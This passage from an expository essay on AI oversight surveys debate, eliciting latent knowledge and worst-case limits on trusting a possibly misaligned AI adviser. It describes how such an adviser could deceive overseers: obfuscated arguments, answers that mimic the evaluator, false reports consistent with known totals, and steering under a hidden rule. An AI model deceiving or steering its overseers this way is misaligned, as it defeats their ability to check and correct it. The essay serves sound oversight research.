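An overseer who can't check a component directly might ask the adviser to break it down further. For example, the adviser could support its figure for u by listing every kind of incident and explaining how existing checks would catch each one. The overseer would then examine the items until one turned out to be false.

AI safety researchers have studied this idea through debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it. One system might submit a large program and the other might claim it contains a fault. After a few exchanges, the dispute might narrow to which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

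In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor from 2 to 92, so the debater splits the claim into nine smaller ones: no factor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on up to none from 81 to 92. The first eight are true, but the last is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97.

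Anyone can find the false claim here by trying a few divisions. If the number is hundreds of digits long, a computer can still quickly show that it isn't prime, but no known method lets ordinary computers find its factors in a reasonable time. Both debaters then know that one of the smaller claims is false, but neither knows which. If the honest debater has to point to the false one to win, it loses even though it knows it is right. Checking the smaller claims one by one fails in the same way, and splitting them further doesn't help.

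This danger is greatest when the adviser chooses how to divide the question. In the permissions example, the overseer chose the five components, which gives some protection. That protection disappears if the adviser then supplies its own breakdown of u.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different form of debate. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each part without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward only if it has the direction right, and the reward is proportional to the estimator's error. The debate then repeats on that part, until a human judge settles the final, simplest question.

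Suppose the prover offers 100 parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each part a 99% chance of being true and still hold that they can't all be true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only one percentage point. The estimator no longer needs to find the false part, because the prover can't find it either and so can't exploit it. If the prover uses the same strategy at the next level, the error shrinks to about one in 10,000.

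The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. It also proves that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it knows the answers to all its parts and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

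If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a majority vote among them has a ρ of 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of changing, however the errors are related. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to undermine the proof. The method rejects arguments that are too fragile, even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

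A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The guarantee's bound on the estimator's effort also grows exponentially with q, the number of parts at each level. It includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is about 33,000 for five parts and a billion for ten. The theorem therefore identifies a class of arguments that this kind of debate can judge safely, but it is not yet known how many of the arguments an overseer cares about belong to that class.

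### A good record on the questions that can be checked

An overseer might instead train the adviser on questions with known answers, reward correct answers and hope that it stays honest on other questions. Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding correct answers can't guarantee that the system will do so.

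An "evaluation simulator" gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, so it gives the same answer as an honest system on every question that the evaluator judges correctly. For example, an engineer might train a model to say whether computer code is correct by marking its answers. If the engineer never makes a mistake in training, nobody can tell from the marks whether the model has learned to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. The difference appears only later, when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

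The impossibility theorem has four conditions:

- the training reward follows the evaluator's best guess about the truth;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes during training;
- the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training;
- the training method has no preference among systems that perform optimally across the training situations.

Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system, though the theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. A stronger companion result shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the system can learn, then under some further technical assumptions every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

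A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest about a question that someone will later score. Friedl and colleagues ask a different question, whether training can produce a system that stays honest when nobody will score its answer. In the permissions example, an adviser with a perfect record on p could therefore report the true u, or it could report whatever figure the overseer would accept, even if it doesn't have wider permissions as a goal.

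The fourth condition leaves room for a solution, because a training method could favour honest systems on grounds other than their answers, such as what happens inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest research in that direction but don't offer a solution themselves.

### When the checker doesn't know the answer

Many checks depend on a person's judgment, and people tend to trust a system that is usually right. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people talking to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. This seemed encouraging, but *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the transcripts and gives a less hopeful explanation.

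On factual questions, people who ended up right had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and accuracy was highest among people who sent none. This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. Doing this can produce more correct answers than either the person or the model would give alone. If a person knows 40% of the answers for certain and a model is right 75% of the time on the rest, the pair will score 85% even if the person catches none of the model's errors.

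Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions they probably couldn't answer alone. A version of GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time by itself. People who could question the model scored 69%. Those who also saw its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model's own score.

In the main experiment, 106 people spent several weeks on 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They read an answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half also received research questions that the model wrote to help them test its answer. The research questions gave them no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

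These models are several generations old, and the participants judged whole answers to questions outside their expertise. Comparing a reported incident rate with a log requires less judgment and gives the overseer less opportunity to defer to the adviser. Estimating L is closer to what the participants did, since the overseer must read about past incidents and decide which are relevant. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as one who doesn't know which answer the model favours. For a numerical component, the overseer can come close to this by writing down an estimate before reading the adviser's.

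## The case for limiting what any answer can change

Even if an adviser knows the whole formula and nobody detects its lies, it can do only as much damage as the overseer's rule allows. The overseer can therefore assume that a misaligned adviser knows everything about the decision and will give the most harmful answer it can, then choose a rule that keeps the harm tolerable. But the same rule also limits how much a helpful answer can improve the decision.

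### A false report that fits the known figures

Fudenberg and Liang work out this trade-off for a medical decision. A designer, who has the overseer's role, decides which patients get a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows from past data that the treatment helps 40% of patients, but not which ones. Treating everyone would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient, so without more information the designer treats nobody and gets 0.

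The designer then picks an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks an AI system how the attribute relates to the treatment's success. The system reports a joint distribution, which here amounts to the share of each group that the treatment would help. The designer treats every group whose reported share is at least half. The system therefore supplies a component and never recommends treating anyone, but it knows the rule that turns its figures into treatments.

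Suppose the treatment would in fact help everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one.

| Group | Share of patients | True share helped | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Larger | 60% | 0% | 67% |
| All patients | 100% | 40% | 40% |

After an honest report, the designer treats the smaller group and gains 0.4. After the false report, the designer treats the larger group, helps nobody and loses 0.6. The designer can't detect the lie from past data, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the overall figure the designer already knows.

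If the designer had let the system choose the patients, a misaligned system would have picked the same 60% and the loss would also have been 0.6, so asking for the distribution instead of a recommendation gave no protection. A system that knows the rule can pick the decision it wants and then report figures that produce it.

The known total does constrain the system in other cases. If the treatment helped only 30% of patients and the attribute split them 30/70, the system couldn't get the larger group treated. Even if it placed every patient who benefits in that group, only 43% of the group would benefit.

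### Letting the system affect only small groups

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy builds on that constraint. Suppose the treatment helps 30% of patients and the designer is willing to mistreat at most 10%. The designer gives the system only attributes that pick out 10% of patients. The system can get those patients treated, but not the other 90%, because that would require at least 45% of all patients to benefit and only 30% do. The designer therefore gains or loses at most 0.1.

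Limiting what an answer can change works even if the system knows exactly whom the treatment would help. The designer's decision can respond only to certain differences between patients, so a lie about anything else has no effect.

The limit restricts an aligned system just as much. With an attribute that picked out 30% of patients, it might have identified everyone who would benefit, for a gain of 0.3. Under the 10% limit, a fifth of all patients miss a treatment that would have helped them. Each unit of protection removes one unit of possible benefit.

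The terms are worse in the original example, where the treatment helps 40%. Fudenberg and Liang identify three policies in that example, which they call the distrust, hedge and trust points.

| Policy | Share of patients picked out | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | none | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The hedge's limit is 20% because if the attribute picks out fewer than 20% of patients, more than 80% remain, and the 40% who benefit can't be half of those remaining. At 20% or more, a misaligned system can choose which of the two groups to have treated. Moving from the hedge to full trust therefore raises the best result by 0.2 but lowers the worst by 0.4.

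If the designer weights the two results by the chances that the system is aligned or misaligned, trusting the system is best when the chance of misalignment is below one-third, the hedge is best between one-third and one-half, and ignoring the system is best above one-half. This calculation is cautious because the worst result also assumes the least favourable facts about the patients.

### A quota in place of a report

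In a June 2026 revision of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang no longer have the system report a distribution. Instead, the designer fixes the share of patients to treat, and the system chooses which ones. With a 40% quota in the original example, the best result is still 0.4, but the worst improves from −0.6 to −0.4. In this example, asking for a conclusion under a quota is safer than asking for a component without one. They show that the designer never does better by asking for the distribution, because a misaligned system can then manipulate how many patients are treated as well as which ones.

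A quota reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss. If the designer doesn't limit how informative the attributes are, each unit of possible gain still comes with a unit of possible loss. To improve that ratio, the designer has to restrict what the attributes can reveal.

Suppose the treatment helps 4/9 of patients and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. With unrestricted attributes, no quota is worth more than treating nobody. But suppose the designer can choose attributes so that, however the system sorts the patients, the treatment helps at least a third of every group. The designer then sets a quota of one-sixth. An aligned system can still fill it entirely with patients who benefit, for a gain of 1/6. A misaligned system can't avoid helping a third of those it selects, so the loss is only 1/6 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1/18. The weighted value is

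3/8 × 1/6 − 5/8 × 1/18 = 1/36,

which is small but positive.

When a treatment probably won't help, the designer should allow information that identifies patients who would clearly benefit and limit information that identifies patients who clearly wouldn't. When a treatment probably will help, the reverse applies. The designer should therefore rely on the system most where the odds are closest to even. In an example with three age groups, the treatment helps 4/9 of the youngest, 7/10 of the middle group and 1/10 of the oldest. As the designer becomes more cautious, the system's answers stop affecting decisions for the oldest group first and the youngest last.

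The designer has to know how informative an attribute could be before handing it over. That is hard to know when the reason for using the system is that it may find patterns nobody else has noticed.

Quotas also suit decisions in which each mistake does about the same harm, because they limit the number of tasks affected but not the total damage. In the permissions example, the harm varies by task. Suppose the overseer lets the adviser choose 100 tasks out of a thousand for wider permissions. If a misaligned adviser could foresee which tasks would go wrong, it would include all of them. The overseer would save $3,000 of staff time and still expect to lose $40,000, which is worse than widening permissions on every task.

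### Discounting extreme answers

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) put the limit on the answer itself. With a known probability, their adviser is aligned and reports its true belief; otherwise, it may say anything. The overseer wants the rule with the best guaranteed average result, whatever a misaligned adviser does.

The best rule provably always amounts to setting a trust region, a range of reported beliefs that the overseer takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, the overseer acts as if the adviser had reported the nearest point on its boundary. "Nearest" here means the belief in the region that would lead to the best action if the report were true.

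For a yes-or-no question, the region is an interval of probabilities. Suppose an honest estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the stakes are symmetric around 50%. Dworczak and Smolin's equations then give the following intervals.

| Chance that the adviser is aligned | Reports taken at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none; the overseer stays at 50% |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
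| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

With a 90% chance of alignment, the overseer should treat a report of 99% as if it were 76%. A misaligned adviser does the most harm by reporting a very high figure when its true estimate is below 50%, so a very high report could come from either kind of adviser. Honest estimates above 76% average 88%. The true estimates behind a misaligned adviser's high reports average 25%. About 81% of high reports are honest, so the average estimate behind them is

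0.81 × 88% + 0.19 × 25% ≈ 76%.

The boundary is therefore the value the overseer assigns to an extreme report after allowing for the chance that it is a lie. The overseer doesn't need to discount moderate reports, because a misaligned adviser can do more harm with an extreme one.

This protection works even if the adviser knows exactly where the boundaries are. The overseer also doesn't have to keep a promise that later becomes inconvenient, as they would in the tests that Chen and colleagues study, because acting on the boundary is already the best response to an extreme report, at least when there are finitely many possible beliefs.

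### How much trust is enough

The threshold of one-half is easiest to see with an adviser that knows for certain whether a statement is true. An aligned adviser tells the truth and a misaligned one says the opposite, so when both are equally likely, the answer carries no information.

A misaligned adviser has a harder time misleading people when there are more possible answers. Suppose an incident has ten equally likely causes, and the adviser knows the right one but has only a 20% chance of being aligned. If it is misaligned, it can avoid naming the right cause, but it has to spread its lies over the other nine. The cause the adviser names therefore has a 20% chance of being right, compared with about 9% for each of the others. The answer becomes worthless only if the chance of alignment is 10% or less.

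Dworczak and Smolin show that the threshold always lies between 1/n and 1/2, where n is the number of possible states of the world. Its exact value depends on what the adviser knows. An adviser that is probably misaligned can therefore be useful, but only if the overseer can act on a small shift in the odds.

A choice between two actions usually doesn't allow that. If the overseer has no other information, the best rule is to follow every report or ignore them all, and an adviser with less than a 50% chance of being aligned is useless however many states there are. Even a fairly trustworthy adviser may not be enough when the stakes are uneven. At a 90% chance of alignment, following the adviser helps only if the expected gain from acting when it is right to act and the expected loss from acting when it is wrong differ by less than a factor of nine. If the expected loss is a hundred times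 the gain, the chance of alignment has to be at least about 99%.

An overseer with private evidence should use all of it, first applying the limit to the AI system's report and then combining the two in the ordinary way. Dworczak and Smolin add that, in their model, the overseer can publish the rule but should never disclose its evidence to the AI system. An AI system that had seen the evidence could choose to lie only when the overseer had nothing to contradict it.

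### A cap on the cost of an incident

A simple version of this approach would limit how far the adviser's answer can change one of the five factors in the permissions example. The cost of an uncaught incident, L, is a natural choice because it is the hardest to check. Suppose the overseer studies past incidents before asking the adviser and estimates L at $50,000. The overseer then treats any answer below $40,000 as $40,000.

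| Adviser's answer for L | Ratio without the cap | Ratio with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $40,000 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| $20,000 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| $5,000 | 7.50 | 0.94 |

If the other four answers are honest, no lie about L can now push the ratio past 1. Without the cap, any answer below $37,500 would have done so.

But suppose the overseer's estimate was wrong and an uncaught incident really costs $20,000. Wider permissions would then save $30 a task against an expected loss of $16. An honest adviser would answer $20,000, but the overseer would round that up to $40,000 and refuse the wider permissions. Over a thousand tasks, the cap would cost the overseer $14,000.

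A matching cap on high answers could be more dangerous. Suppose better monitoring had halved u, the share of incidents nobody catches, to 0.2, which raises the ratio to 1.5 when L is $50,000. An honest adviser then correctly warns that an uncaught incident would cost $500,000, which lowers the ratio to 0.15. If the overseer capped the answer at $62,500, the ratio would be 1.2 and the overseer would widen the permissions despite the warning. An overseer who fears only an adviser that wants wider permissions should therefore leave high answers uncapped. An adviser that wanted to keep permissions narrow could exploit this, but it would cause lost savings rather than an incident.

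### Advisers that aren't out to do harm

One objection is that the worst case is too severe. Fudenberg and Liang assume that a misaligned system tries to do as much harm as it can, and they leave partly aligned systems for later work. Dworczak and Smolin reply that the reason to plan for the worst case is that we cannot rule out any output from a misaligned system, not that we believe the system is hostile.

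An overseer can do better by ruling out some outputs. Bergemann and colleagues consider an AI system that wants only somewhat more of something than its designer does. The right level of an action, such as an amount to spend, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The system knows the right level but prefers to exceed it by b, and the designer's loss is the square of the error. If b is known and at most one-half, the best cap on the system's action is 1 − b.

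If b is 0.25, the designer should cap the action at 0.75. The average loss is then 0.042, compared with 0.063 if the designer left the system uncapped and 0.083 if the designer ignored it and always chose 0.5. The cap takes effect only when the right level is above 0.5, so it leaves half of the system's choices unchanged.

When the designer doesn't know the bias, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided no possible bias exceeds that cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the cap is 0.71. This is slightly tighter than the 0.75 cap for a known bias of 0.25, which is the same average.

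These results are much better than a one-for-one trade, but they depend on knowing that the system errs in one direction and still aims to get close to the right level. A cap of 0.75 wouldn't stop a hostile system from choosing 0 when the right level was 1. An overseer who already knew the system's bias was mild would also have less reason to ask for components.

### Where the probability comes from

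Both approaches to hostile advisers also need an estimate of the chance that the adviser is aligned. Dworczak and Smolin take it as given, and Fudenberg and Liang leave the weight on the worst case to the designer. The result can be very sensitive to this estimate. In the intervals above, an overseer who puts the chance at 90% accepts a range of 52 percentage points, while one who puts it at 60% accepts a range of 10. An adviser's good record on checkable questions does little to show which estimate is right.

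The overseer may be able to manage with a rougher figure by asking for less. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), by Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, distinguishes handing an AI system every decision from handing it only particular kinds. If the system's values differ at all from the overseer's, handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but handing over particular kinds can be reasonable even when the system is moderately misaligned. An overseer might reasonably use an adviser to estimate hours saved without trusting it on the cost of an incident. This still depends on what the overseer believes about the system, but the overseer makes a narrower judgment about each use instead of a single judgment about the adviser.

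### Several caps at once

Capping each answer separately does little to stop an adviser that slants every answer. If the overseer allows each of the five factors to shift by a factor of 1.25 in favour of wider permissions, the adviser can multiply the ratio by 1.25⁵, or about 3, raising it from 0.75 to 2.29. Caps tight enough to prevent this would also discard almost all the information an honest adviser could provide.

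If one adviser supplies all five answers, the limit should apply to their combined effect rather than to each answer separately, because the adviser is either aligned on all five or misaligned on all five. The overseer could let the answers together raise the ratio to at most 1.25 times its own estimate. The adviser could then raise the ratio no higher than 0.94, however it spread its lies across the answers.

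An honest adviser couldn't get past 0.94 either. For a yes-or-no decision, a combined cap that prevents lies from turning a "no" into a "yes" also prevents the truth from doing so, and the overseer gains nothing by asking. The answers become useful again if the overseer has an intermediate option, such as widening permissions for only the least dangerous actions. Alternatively, Dworczak and Smolin suggest that an answer beyond the limit could trigger further tests or a second opinion. A reported cost of $20,000 would then count as $40,000 while the overseer went back to the incident records to check the lower figure.

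## Does hiding the rule remove the reason to lie?

Checks and caps can work even when the adviser knows the whole formula. Hiding the formula is a more ambitious approach, meant to leave the adviser with no reason to lie. The closest theory concerns committees, where members often answer component questions and a fixed rule then derives the decision from their answers.

### Committees that vote on reasons

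Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one set of collective judgments. Under premise-based voting, the group votes on each reason for a decision, and a fixed rule determines the conclusion from those votes. Under conclusion-based voting, the group votes only on the conclusion.

*Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information* (Terzopoulou and Endriss, 2019) gives the example of five professors deciding whether a colleague should get tenure. The university requires excellence in research, teaching and service to the profession.

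| Is the candidate... | Alice | Bob | Carol | Deniz | Enrique | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent at research? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, 3–2 |
| excellent at teaching? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 3–2 |
| excellent at service? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 4–1 |
| deserving of tenure? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No, 3–2 |

Only two of the five voters think the candidate deserves tenure, so the candidate does not get it under conclusion-based voting. Under premise-based voting the candidate gets tenure, because each of the three reasons has majority support.

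Alice would rather refuse. If she votes "no" on research, against her real opinion, research fails and so does the candidate. She doesn't need to know how the others will vote, because a "no" on any reason can only hurt the candidate's chances. She can therefore vote "no" on all three without risk that the lie will backfire.

A voting procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can do better by voting untruthfully. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows that premise-based voting is strategy-proof for people who care only about the group's verdicts on the reasons. The group decides each reason by a separate majority vote, so a false vote on research can only move the verdict on research away from what the voter believes.

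The protection disappears when people care only about the outcome. Opponents of tenure do best to vote "no" on every reason, and supporters do best to vote "yes" on every reason. In the example, Alice, Deniz and Enrique vote "no" throughout and each reason fails by 3–2, which is how the committee would have voted on tenure itself. Dietrich and List prove that whenever a conclusion requires all of the reasons, or any one of them, the two procedures have equilibria that lead to the same conclusion if people care only about the outcome.

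### Hiding the other votes

Terzopoulou and Endriss ask whether it helps to hide from members how their colleagues will vote. If a member cares only about the conclusion, even complete secrecy is not enough, because voting "no" on everything is safe whatever the others do.

The answer changes if members care most about the conclusion but would also like the minutes to record their true opinions of the reasons. Hiding the other members' votes on two of the reasons is then enough to stop them from lying. Suppose Alice knows that her colleagues are split 2–2 on research but knows nothing about their votes on teaching and service. A false "no" on research might defeat the candidate. But her colleagues may all have voted "no" on teaching, in which case the candidate has already lost and the lie would only put a false verdict on research in the minutes. Terzopoulou and Endriss assume that people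 lie only when a lie might help them and can't hurt them, so Alice tells the truth.

They call the amount of information withheld negligible, but this is true only when there are many reasons. They measure it as roughly the share of all possible voting patterns that a member can't rule out. With four colleagues and three reasons, hiding the votes on two reasons leaves 256 of 4,096 patterns, or about 6%. With ten reasons, it leaves 256 out of about a trillion. In the tenure case, the committee would still have to hide the votes on two of its three questions.

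The assumption about caution matters more. Suppose Alice weighs the chances instead, and cares ten times as much about the conclusion as about one correct entry in the minutes. She then lies about research whenever she sees more than a 10% chance that teaching and service will both pass. If the conclusion takes absolute priority, as it does in the model, she lies whenever she sees any chance that both will pass.

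Alice also knows throughout that "no" counts against tenure. Terzopoulou and Endriss give another example in which a member doesn't know which way a vote counts. A political party will create a new secretarial post only if exactly one of the leader and the deputy leader votes for it and at least half of the other members agree. The leader wants the post, and so should vote "yes" if the deputy votes "no", and "no" if the deputy votes "yes". A leader who knows nothing about the deputy's vote can't tell whether lying would help create the post or block it, so a cautious leader tells the truth.

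In *Strategic manipulation in judgment aggregation under higher-level reasoning*, Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021) also let the two leaders think about each other's lies. If neither knows anything about the other's opinion, both stay honest however far ahead they think. If they know each other's opinions and motives, each further step of reasoning can change the best vote, and both are honest only at every fourth step. More generally, a procedure that people can manipulate at the first step of reasoning never becomes permanently safe at later steps.

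### From a committee to one adviser

When a single adviser answers all the questions, the overseer has no colleagues' votes to hide, but it can hide its formula, threshold and other evidence, which determine whether an answer changes the decision. The negative result still applies. An adviser that cares only about the conclusion and knows which way each answer counts can lie safely, however much else the overseer hides. In the permissions example, it can overstate the hours saved and understate the cost of an incident without knowing the formula.

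The adviser is also in a stronger position than Alice, who has only one vote in five on each reason. Alice wants the committee to agree with what she believes, but other people may not want a group to share their beliefs. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but will pay higher taxes if the group reaches that judgment. The owner has a reason to vote against that belief under either procedure, and would have a reason to lie even if the group adopted whatever opinion the owner stated.

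A misaligned adviser resembles the owner. It may want wider permissions even though it believes they are dangerous, and it may not care whether the minutes record its true opinions. The overseer can therefore take little reassurance from the positive results about committees unless something else makes the adviser value accuracy.

### How much steering survives an unknown weight

The committee examples suggest that hiding which way an answer counts helps more than hiding how much it counts. A short calculation, which none of these papers makes, shows how much more.

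Let S be the adviser's report, measured from the overseer's prior estimate, so that S = 0 means the adviser repeats what the overseer already thought. Let w be the weight of the report under the combining rule, so that the report moves the outcome by wS. The adviser wants to move the outcome by r and minimises the expected squared miss:

E[(wS − r)²] = E[w²]S² − 2rE[w]S + r².

The average is over the weights the adviser considers possible. The best report is

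S = r × E[w] / E[w²].

On average this moves the outcome by E[w] × S, so the adviser achieves the following share of its aim:

E[w]² / E[w²].

| What the adviser believes about the weight | Best report | Average share of its aim achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for certain | 1.67r | 100% |
| 0.8 or 0.4, equally likely | 1.5r | 90% |
| 1 or 0.1, equally likely | 1.09r | 60% |
| 0.6 or 0, equally likely | 1.67r | 50% |
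| +0.6 with 80% chance, otherwise −0.6 | r | 36% |
| +0.6 or −0.6, equally likely | 0 | 0% |

An adviser that can't tell whether its answer has a weight of 0.8 or 0.4 still gets 90% of what it wants. With any two equally likely weights of the same sign, it gets at least half. Hiding the sign can reduce that share to zero, but an adviser that is 80% confident of the sign still gets 36%.

The permissions formula fits this model if we take logarithms, which turn its multiplication into addition. Hours of human review then have a weight of +1 if the overseer treats review as a cost and −1 if the overseer treats it as a safeguard. Suppose the overseer's prior estimate is half an hour and the adviser wants to double the ratio from 0.75 to 1.5. If the adviser knows that review counts as a cost, it reports one hour. If it is 80% confident, it reports about 0.76 hours, which raises the ratio to 1.14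 if it is right and lowers it to 0.49 if it is wrong. If it has no idea how review counts, it reports half an hour.

Imperfect guesses become more useful when the adviser answers several questions, because the mistakes partly cancel. Suppose five answers have weights of equal size, and the adviser guesses the sign of each weight independently.

| Confidence in each sign | Share achieved with one answer | Share achieved with five answers |
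|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 4% | 17% |
| 80% | 36% | 74% |
| 90% | 64% | 90% |

An overseer who asks five questions therefore needs to hide the signs much better than one who asks a single question. The exception is when a single secret would reverse all five signs, such as which of two opposite proposals the overseer is considering. The adviser then has only one thing to guess, so the extra questions don't help it.

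Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, study a related problem in which an adviser doesn't know whether the person it advises will also consult a second AI system. Consultation would reduce the weight of the adviser's recommendation. Suppose the chance of consultation is 50%, and the second system would have as much influence as the adviser and the person's prior opinion combined. Consultation then halves the adviser's weight, as in the 0.8-or-0.4 case. The adviser's expected squared miss is 10% of the squared gap between its target and the second system's answer. The weight is always positive in this model, so the adviser always knows which way to push.

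Their experiment suggests that an adviser doesn't need to know the exact weights. In an online forecasting game with 69 participants, they tested a simple policy of offsetting the second system's error. The policy assumed that people ignored their own first guess and weighted the two recommendations equally. In rounds with both recommendations, people kept about a third of the weight on their first guess, but the policy still made their final forecasts more accurate on average than unadjusted advice did. This adviser was steering people toward the right answer, but a misaligned one could use the same method.

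Liu and Sinchaisri also consider a second system whose answer the adviser can only partly predict. The adviser then misses its target by more, but it still adjusts its report to offset whatever it can predict. The same is true of any secret that only adds to the outcome or subtracts from it. If the overseer adds an independent estimate that the adviser can't see, the adviser's best report in the calculation above depends only on what it expects that estimate to be.

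### An adviser that can't steer may still be useless

That calculation does not use the true answer. When the adviser has no idea of the sign, it reports S = 0, the overseer's prior estimate, because any other report would move the outcome in a direction it can't predict. If the overseer expects half an hour of review and the truth is 12 minutes, the adviser still says half an hour, which does no harm but gives the overseer no new information.

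Honesty therefore needs a reward of its own, such as a scoring rule on questions the overseer can later settle. Let T be the true answer, also measured from the prior estimate, and suppose the adviser pays a penalty of κ(S − T)² for inaccuracy. Its best report becomes

S = (rE[w] + κT) / (E[w²] + κ).

Liu and Sinchaisri derive a formula of the same form for an adviser that pays a cost for departing from a fixed recommendation.

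If the adviser knows only that the weight is equally likely to be +0.6 or −0.6, the first term disappears and the report no longer depends on the adviser's aim. The penalty makes the report informative, and with κ = 3.24 the report goes 90% of the way from the prior estimate to the truth. If the adviser knows that the weight is +0.6, the same penalty produces a report of 0.9T + 0.17r, so the adviser's aim still distorts it.

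If the rule isn't hidden, a dislike of lying may not be enough to keep the sender honest. Kartik studies a sender that incurs a penalty for misrepresenting what it knows, and finds that it almost always exaggerates anyway. However large the penalty, senders with the most extreme information give the same message, so the receiver can't tell them apart.

### The need for a cautious adviser

Because the calculation squares the miss, the adviser also dislikes gambling. An adviser that wanted only the highest possible outcome would care only about the average, E[w] × S. It would be indifferent between all reports if both signs were equally likely, but with the slightest reason to favour one sign, it would tell the largest lie it could get away with.

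A yes-or-no decision can make guessing attractive. In the permissions example, an honest report already gets a "no", so the adviser has nothing to lose by guessing the sign. Hiding the sign halves its chance of success but doesn't remove the reason to try. The overseer could give the adviser something to lose by adding a third option, such as narrowing the permissions if the ratio falls below 0.6. An adviser that reported 0.7 hours of review would then get wider permissions if review counted as a cost and narrower ones if it counted as a safeguard.

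Economists who study pay have found a similar dependence on caution. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) compares transparent pay schemes with opaque ones, which leave workers uncertain how the employer will weigh different measures of their performance. The paper traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions.

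In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer wants a balance, but only the worker knows which task is easier. No menu of contracts with fixed rates of pay for each task will get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks. A contract generous enough to make one type work on its harder task is even more attractive to the other type, who finds that task easier. Under the opaque scheme, a coin toss after the work is done decides which task earns the higher rate.

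Suppose a worker has ten hours, and each hour produces one unit on the easier task or 0.9 on the harder one. The employer pays for only one task, chosen by the coin. If the worker spends all ten hours on the easier task, the employer pays for ten units or none, an average of five. If the worker splits the time to produce equal amounts of both, the employer pays for about 4.7 units either way. A worker who doesn't mind risk chooses the first plan, and a cautious one chooses the second.

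Ederer and colleagues prove that the opaque scheme can beat every transparent one of this kind, for example when workers only slightly prefer one task to the other, or when they are very averse to risk and the employer measures performance accurately. A transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private information, if the worker is too tolerant of risk to balance the tasks, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. A cautious worker also demands higher pay for accepting the risk of the opaque scheme.

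An overseer could use a similar lottery to get an adviser to take equal care over every question. The lottery would work only if the adviser disliked risk, and it would be less effective if the adviser had a stake in the answers. Ederer and colleagues also note that their result depends on limiting the employer to simple linear pay. If the employer could use contracts of any complexity, some transparent contract would give the worker the same incentives at a lower cost.

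### A secret rule is a lottery

Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove a more general result, a revelation principle for AI systems. Suppose a designer commits to some way of questioning a system, in any format, and the system responds in the way that serves it best. The designer can achieve the same result by asking the system directly for its type, meaning what it wants, what it can do, what it believes and how well it can observe the world, and then telling it what to do. The designer sets the rewards so that honesty and obedience are the system's best choice.

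In the proof's new mechanism, the designer asks the system for its type, works out how a system of that type would have answered the original questions, and applies the original rule to those answers. If a system could gain by claiming to be another type, it could also have gained by giving that type's answers to the original questions. But its original answers were already its best choice, so it can't gain by lying about its type. The argument requires that any system able to pass itself off as another type can also give that type's answers. Bergemann and colleagues ensure this by assuming that a system can hide abilities it has but can't fake abilities it lacks.

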